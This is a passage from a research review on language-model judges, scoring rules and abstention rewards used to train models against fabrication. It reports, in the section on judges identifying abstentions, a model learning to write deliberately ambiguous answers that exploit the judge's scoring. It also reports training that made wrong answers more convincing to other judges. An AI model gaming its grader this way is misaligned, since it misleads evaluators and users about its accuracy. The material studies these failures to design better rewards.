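It is unclear how far these findings extend to larger models and longer answers. The evidence comes mainly from one preprint, in which most comparisons use two to six runs. Three smaller models showed a similar but weaker pattern. Yue and Vance also looked for the same effect in open-ended requests, but they trained no model on that task because the judges' rejections were not concentrated in any category.

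Yue and Vance's finding that single verdicts don't carry over to other questions also depends on their training method, which used a penalty to keep each model close to its untrained version. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new TriviaQA questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6%. In other subjects, accepted errors may also affect answers to other questions. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that training on a judge's verdicts in school mathematics made a model's wrong answers more convincing to other judges as well, without making the model more accurate.

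### A model graded by its own majority vote

If so little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions, a model might learn to abstain without a knowledgeable grader. Yue and Vance tested this by using the model's own answers from before this training as the answer key. The model answered each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer counted as correct, even if it was false. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

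Across the six combinations of model and dataset, this method scored an average of 0.2 points below the real answer key, well within the margin of error. The models refused to answer for only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. The method also takes little compute, since it needs 24,000 short answers before training, while a judge grades up to 30,720 answers during training.

Voting across a model's repeated answers works because models often give different answers to the same question when they lack the relevant knowledge. The chatbot that gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation would fail the vote, so training would reward it for abstaining. But if a model gave the same false album date in 25 of 32 attempts, the vote would reward the fabrication.

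Qwen2.5 had this problem on TriviaQA. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time. Training with the vote therefore taught it to answer nearly everything, and it scored 3.4 points below the version trained with the answer key. In two earlier runs, it scored as well as that version when the vote required 27 answers to agree instead of 20.

Choosing that number still requires some questions with known answers. Even 100 such questions gave only a rough estimate for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, usually between 15 and 31 matching answers. The best graders also did better than the vote. Training with Sonnet added 2.0 points on average, and training with the judge that saw the reference added 3.1. The vote beats small judges without a reference because it avoids their leniency and most of the lost categories.

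### When the judge also identifies abstentions

Yue and Vance used a program to identify abstentions. Gao and colleagues report that when they instead used a language model judge to sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, the model in training learned to write ambiguous answers. The judge could count such an answer as correct if it contained the right information and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for errors.

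An ambiguous answer can score higher than either a plain answer or an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1, and the model has a 20% chance of getting the album date right. A plain answer earns −0.6 points on average. An ambiguous answer, such as "It may have been November 14, though that isn't certain", earns 0.2 on average if the judge treats it as correct when the date is right and as an abstention when it is wrong. With such a judge, the ambiguous answer has the highest expected score at any confidence between 0 and 100%.

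Gao and colleagues observed this but give no figures for how often it happened. To prevent it, they searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and counted any response containing one as an abstention. The judge then decided only whether the remaining responses were correct. A response that combines a guess with "I don't know" can no longer earn the point for a correct answer, so there is no reason to add the guess.

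The search can still give abstention credit to a response that makes a claim. In one of their examples, a model had to say what would happen after farmers hunted away the local hawks. It replied that the chicken population would probably increase but that it didn't know the exact outcome. This counted as an abstention, although the expected answer was more mice and rats. The SimpleQA grader's rule that hedging doesn't excuse a wrong answer would prevent this, but a judge would have to apply it reliably throughout training.

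## Tests of remedies

The simplest remedy for a judge that can't recognise a fabrication is to give it a correct reference answer. In tests by Krumdick and colleagues, this restored most of the lost agreement with experts. But answer keys have gaps, and judges sometimes override them. Reference answers also leave the scoring rule unchanged, so researchers have separately tried telling models the penalty for an error and training them with that penalty.

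### Giving the judge facts

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines correct answers that an answer key marks wrong. It uses EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five question-answering systems, each labeled by whether it agrees with a list of reference answers. Human annotators who looked up the facts found 26 correct answers that EVOUNA had labeled incorrect. Judges that saw only the reference answers gave these answers mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339 out of 1, while judges that received retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780.

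The 26 answers are in the sample because the references failed on them, so the gap overstates how much facts help in general. The researchers also used these answers while developing their grader, FactForm. They then finalized its design and their success criteria before testing it on 998 new answers.

FactForm starts from the question alone. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia search queries, and a second call condenses the results into a short note or reports that they don't settle the question. The answer under review plays no part in the search, so a fabrication can't steer the evidence towards itself. The judge then fills in a form, which a program converts into a score:

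- An answer that matches a reference gets 1.
- If it differs from the references, it gets 1 when the note supports it and 0 when the note contradicts it.
- If the note is silent, the judge's own knowledge decides, with 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect".
- A false statement about the very thing asked cuts any of these scores to a quarter.

This makes up 90% of the final score. The other 10% is the judge's overall estimate that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

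Annotators checked 400 of the new answers and could label 384 of them right or wrong. The table gives the mean score for each group and the confidence a model would need before answering scored better, on average, than abstaining. This threshold comes from the earlier formula, (τ−f)/(s−f), with the mean scores for right and wrong answers replacing the acceptance rates s and f.

| Grader | Right answers | Wrong answers | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
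|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Exact match with a reference | 0.179 | 0.010 | never answer | never answer | never answer |
| Right-or-wrong judge, references only | 0.802 | 0.027 | 0.61 | 0.93 | never answer |
| FactForm | 0.918 | 0.073 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

FactForm gives wrong answers more credit than the reference-only judge does, but it distorts the incentive to abstain much less. The reference-only judge gives right answers about a fifth less credit than they deserve. When scoring includes a penalty, this shortfall pushes models to abstain on questions they can answer. Yue and Vance saw the same effect when a string-matching answer key caused models in several of their runs to abstain on every question.

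These are averages over general-knowledge questions, which Wikipedia covers well. For obscure facts, the note will often lack the relevant information. Suppose it lacks the information for the album question. The November date doesn't match the reference, but under the form's rules a mismatch isn't decisive, because the reference list might be incomplete. If the judge is unsure, the date gets at least 0.45, while an abstention gets 0 because it contains no answer.

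Feng and colleagues built FactForm to label answers as right or wrong, so this is a problem only for someone who uses the score directly as a reward. The form has a separate field for whether a response commits to an answer, which a program could use to give abstentions their own credit. Training would also need fairly few searches, since one note serves every response to the same question.

### A judge that overrides its reference

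*Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with wrong ones and had 13 judges each grade two sentences per question, one stating the original answer and one stating the substitute. Each judge was supposed to grade by the reference in the prompt, even if its own answer would have been different.

The table shows the accuracy of five judges on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, when the substitute was a random answer of the same type. Most judges had larger drops on SciQ than on the other datasets.

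| Judge | Original reference | Substitute reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every sentence would score 50%, and judges often rejected sentences that plainly matched the substitute reference. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50%, low enough to imply that it accepted more than a quarter of the sentences that contradicted the reference it was supposed to follow.

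*Judging Against the Reference* concludes that more capable judges are not safer. This holds for size, as some larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones of the same family. But the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Changes to the prompt, such as worked examples and more detailed instructions, didn't solve the problem, but it seems to be shrinking with newer models.

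It is also debatable whether a judge is wrong to ignore a false reference answer, since doing so protects the benchmark from that error. The danger is that a judge will override a correct reference answer because of its own factual error.

One variation in the study comes close to that case. The researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the substitute reference. Judges graded about equally well with this reference and with the original one, which contradicted their answers. The paper describes their grading as reliable when the reference agrees with them, so they must also have followed the original reference most of the time.

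A likely reason is that a judge is less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. If so, a judge that would give the November date on its own will probably still accept October 23 from the prompt. A popular misconception would be harder to correct.

### Anchoring the grade to a rubric

References and facts help a judge that lacks the knowledge to check an answer, but a judge biased against abstentions needs a standard that limits its discretion. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how well judges follow such a standard, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, including essays and translations. Two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and graded all the answers.

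The choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores as the cheap models. Judges also showed no sign of favouring longer answers or answers from their own model family, so a rubric may suppress some of the preferences that appear in open-ended ratings.

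Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects the answers rather than the judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer and no detailed criteria. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the official answer, and judges without it were again too generous.

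The study had no human graders, so it shows that the judges agreed with one another but not that they were right. The judges did pass two basic checks. They gave the published answers 99% of full marks on average, and they gave an empty answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings.

The zero for an empty sheet is correct in an exam, but it shows the limit of this remedy. An exam rubric awards marks for what is on the page, so "I don't know" would presumably earn nothing either, while an invented answer might earn a mark for a criterion it happens to meet. A judge anchored to such a rubric will consistently favour guessing. Gulaya's judges had a rubric that scored refusals below wrong predictions, and they mostly followed it.

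To correct a judge's preference for fabricated answers, the rubric has to state that an abstention ranks above an error. Lin didn't test a rubric with this instruction. Grading answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, as in SimpleQA, achieves the same thing more simply.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Once the labels are sound, a designer can penalise errors, but a penalty that isn't stated to the model gives it no basis for changing its answers. Kalai and colleagues tested adding the scoring rule to each question. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The added text expressed each penalty as the equivalent credit for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 became 75% credit for "I don't know".

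The main aim was to see whether the rule would make developers want a method that reduces fabrication. In the method tested, the model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers are inconsistent. The table shows each model's average score per question without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
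|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every score on ordinary accuracy (first column), so a developer competing on that measure would leave it out. It raises every score when the question states the rule, and it still helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

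The gains in the second column, however, come from a different procedure. Abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, so at a stated penalty of 0 the model instead used its second answer to pick the better of the two. The result therefore shows that a system given the scoring rule can guess when errors aren't penalized and abstain when they are, but not that abstaining and accuracy are compatible.

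The third column also shows that a penalty encourages the check even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty lets the model itself respond to it. Without the check, all four models scored higher when the question stated the penalty of 1, with gains from 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.20 for Grok 4.

GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions when it saw no scoring rule, but on only 1.5% when the question stated that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini at 20.2%, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

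### Why other tests find almost no response

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty for errors. They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and an error lost a stated number of points, up to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions; GPQA, a graduate-level science test; and GSM8K.

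Mohamadi, Wang and Li found the same in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which tested 11 models on GSM8K, GPQA and the medical test MedQA. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even when the penalty for an error was 100 points.

Answering nearly every GSM8K question is reasonable at a penalty of 5, because that penalty calls for abstaining only below 83% confidence and current models mostly get school mathematics right. At a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to 99%, and failing to abstain is hard to defend. On Humanity's Last Exam, where most of the ten models were usually wrong, failing to abstain is hard to defend even at low penalties.

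The wording of the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues propose spelling out what the rule implies, for example that a model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Wang and colleagues gave only the points and also asked the model to "provide your best answer". But in a second version of the prompt, they told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and this made almost no difference. Moon's small models also ignored thresholds stated explicitly in the question.

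The kind of question probably matters more. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and some developers have trained their models to admit when they can't recall one. With science and mathematics problems, a model can try to work out the solution, and this working always ends in an answer.

Both sets of experiments included GPT-5-mini. It abstained on most SimpleQA questions even though the prompt included no penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, its decision to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. The model can abstain, but it doesn't do so on every task. Nobody has tested the same models on both kinds of question, with and without a stated penalty, to measure how much the questions and the prompts each contribute to this difference.

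The two sides also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the four frontier models in the open-rubric tests adjusted too little to avoid negative scores at the higher penalties.

If a model reports its confidence but doesn't act on it, a program can apply the threshold instead. Wang and colleagues calculated that this would have raised the scores of all ten models. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's score would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost zero. These scores are divided by one plus the penalty so that they range from −1 to 1.

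Yet none of the ten would have scored above zero, the score of a program that always abstains. Their confidence was too high for the threshold to filter out enough errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an average confidence of 85%, with a calibration error of 73 points. On these questions, the models' reported confidence often didn't reflect how likely they were to be wrong, although the paper presents them as aware of their uncertainty but not acting on it. On GPQA, where they were better calibrated, nine of the ten would have averaged above zero across all penalties.

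### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't undo a habit learned in training, so the penalty should be part of the training reward. Their reward follows the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. They trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. The last three columns of the table show points per 100 questions, calculated from their results.

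| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Scored with penalty 0 | Scored with penalty 1 | Scored with penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each version does best under the penalty it trained with. The mild penalty is a good trade because it removes nearly half of the errors and loses only one right answer per hundred. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 avoids between three and four more errors but loses another 25 right answers. That is worthwhile only if an error really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

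The same pattern appeared on logic puzzles and medical questions, including a medical test that the models hadn't trained on. Mohamadi and colleagues also compared the mathematics models with one trained to report its confidence, using a program to withhold that model's doubtful answers. It did as well as the mathematics models when errors weren't penalized, but worse when they were.

A developer might prefer a single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the question states. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one by varying the penalty at random and including it in the prompt. This model abstained more as the penalty rose, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separate versions. It did slightly worse than a model trained throughout on the average penalty of 3.6. Since even a model trained with stated penalties responded to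 them weakly, the flat results for untrained models are less surprising.

They also tried to recover some of the lost answers by asking the most cautious version first and passing the questions it declined to less cautious ones. Using four versions in sequence gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, with an average of 1.5 queries per question. The version trained with a penalty of 1 does almost as well alone, with one query.

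In all these runs, a program could check the answers exactly. If a judge graded them instead, the higher penalties would be impractical. Under a penalty of 10, answering can score better than abstaining only if the grader gives right answers more than 91% of the available credit. FactForm barely passes that threshold, and the reference-only judge in the same test falls short. Where no reliable judge is available, short factual questions can be graded by a majority vote of the model's own answers, as Yue and Vance did.

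### Why no single credit works everywhere

A penalty that is too high can stop a model from learning. In the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. A version trained with no penalty solved about 84% of the puzzles, and at that success rate, answering every puzzle under a penalty of 20 loses an average of 2.4 points per puzzle. The model could have earned points by answering only the easy puzzles, but it first had to learn which puzzles were easy.

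The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. About 80 steps into training, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only 10% of them while still declining nearly all the hard ones. The reward also deducted half the penalty for a malformed or overlong response, which may have added to the risk. At a penalty of 20, a long solution that ran out of space lost 10 points.

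The opposite design, with a credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors, has the same problem at the other end of the scale. If an abstention scores 0.05 and a right answer scores 1, abstaining has a higher expected score than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 5%. The credit is negligible for a model that answers most questions correctly, but a model that succeeds on 3% of its attempts at a hard task would score highest by refusing everything.

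GRPO can amplify the effect of a small credit for abstaining even more. Suppose the model answers correctly on 10% of its attempts, so the average reward for answering is 0.10, and the credit for abstaining is 0.05. In a group of seven answers and one abstention, all seven answers will be wrong 48% of the time, leaving the abstention with the only reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the abstention's advantage is then +2.65, the same as with a credit of 0.5. When one of the seven answers is right, the abstention's advantage is only −0.25.

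Across all possible groups, abstaining comes out well ahead of answering, so training makes it more common even though answering earns more reward. As abstentions increase, fewer attempts remain that could succeed, and once the model stops answering, there are no attempts to show whether it has improved. Without the division, the same rewards would favour answering.

The right penalty therefore depends on how bad an error is, how often the model succeeds, how its successes are spread over easy and hard questions, and which training algorithm is used. A developer can't copy it from a study of another model. Mohamadi and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by measuring errors, abstentions and right answers on a separate set of questions. Starting with a low penalty and raising it once the model can solve some of the problems might avoid the early collapse, but in the logic puzzles they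 kept the penalty fixed throughout each run.

### Rewarding a probability instead of a verdict

Judges often know more than their verdicts convey. In Yue and Vance's strictest setting, for example, the judge rejected "Rome" despite giving it a 0.96 probability of being right. A calibrated judge would pass on the probability itself. If it gives an answer probability q of being right, the reward with a penalty λ is

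q − λ(1−q).

With a penalty of 1, the answer "Rome" would earn 0.92 points instead of losing 1 point, so the scoring would give the model no incentive to stop naming the capitals of former states.

A calibrated judge gives a set of answers the same average reward as a perfect judge would. Calibration removes general leniency and strictness, but the judge also has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't measure. GPT-4o gets 39% of its attempts on SimpleQA right, so a judge that assigned 0.39 to every attempt would be perfectly calibrated. Every answer would then lose about 0.2 points, and the model would learn to abstain even on questions it can answer correctly. If 60% of the attempts were right instead, the model would learn to answer everything.

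Asking a judge how sure it is won't produce calibrated probabilities on hard questions. Wang and colleagues found calibration errors of 47 to 85 points on Humanity's Last Exam when models rated their own answers. A developer can correct the probabilities by fitting a curve to labeled answers, but the corrected probabilities will only be as good as the labels.

In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, two models answered questions and reported their confidence. The researchers used exact matching with the references to fit correction curves and to choose between the corrected and original confidence. They then tested the chosen versions, most of them corrected, on 141 new answers using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. The chosen versions beat the original confidence by 0.239 when answers were labeled by exact matching, but were worse by 0.103 when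 humans labeled them.

Exact matching had rejected 42% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, so all its errors favoured lower confidence. For example, if one version gives a right answer a confidence of 1.00 and another gives it 0.72, the second version scores better when the answer is wrongly labelled incorrect. A system that answered only above a confidence of 0.8 would have withheld 57 more right answers per 100 because of these choices, and only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat of the study with 255 new questions, the loss measured with human labels was only 0.017, which could be due to chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

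The pilot concerned models' confidence in their own answers, but fitting a curve to a judge's scores would carry the same risk. A curve fitted to the untrained model's answers may also produce scores that are too high once training has taught the model to write more convincing errors, as happened in Zhou's study. Detecting this would require someone to keep labelling new answers during training.

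### Which remedy treats which problem

The table lists what each remedy can correct and its drawbacks. Corrections to a reward model, such as those of Leng and colleagues, are separate because they apply to raters' preferences rather than to a prompted judge.

| Remedy | Judge's ignorance | Judge's taste | Scoring rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer in the prompt | yes, if the key is right and complete | no | no | needs an answer key; rejects right answers that the key omits |
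| Retrieved facts | yes, if the sources cover the question | no | no | a search for each question; slightly more credit for wrong answers |
| Rubric that ranks abstentions above errors | only if it includes the answer | probably, but untested by Lin | yes, if the score follows the ranking | someone must decide what an abstention is worth |
| Penalty stated in the question | no | no | yes, but many models barely respond | a less natural test, since users rarely state a penalty |
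| Penalty or abstention credit in training | no | no | yes | lost right answers; risk of total abstention; tuning for each model and task |
| Calibrated judge score | corrects leniency and strictness, but adds no knowledge | no | no | accurate labels, renewed as the model changes |
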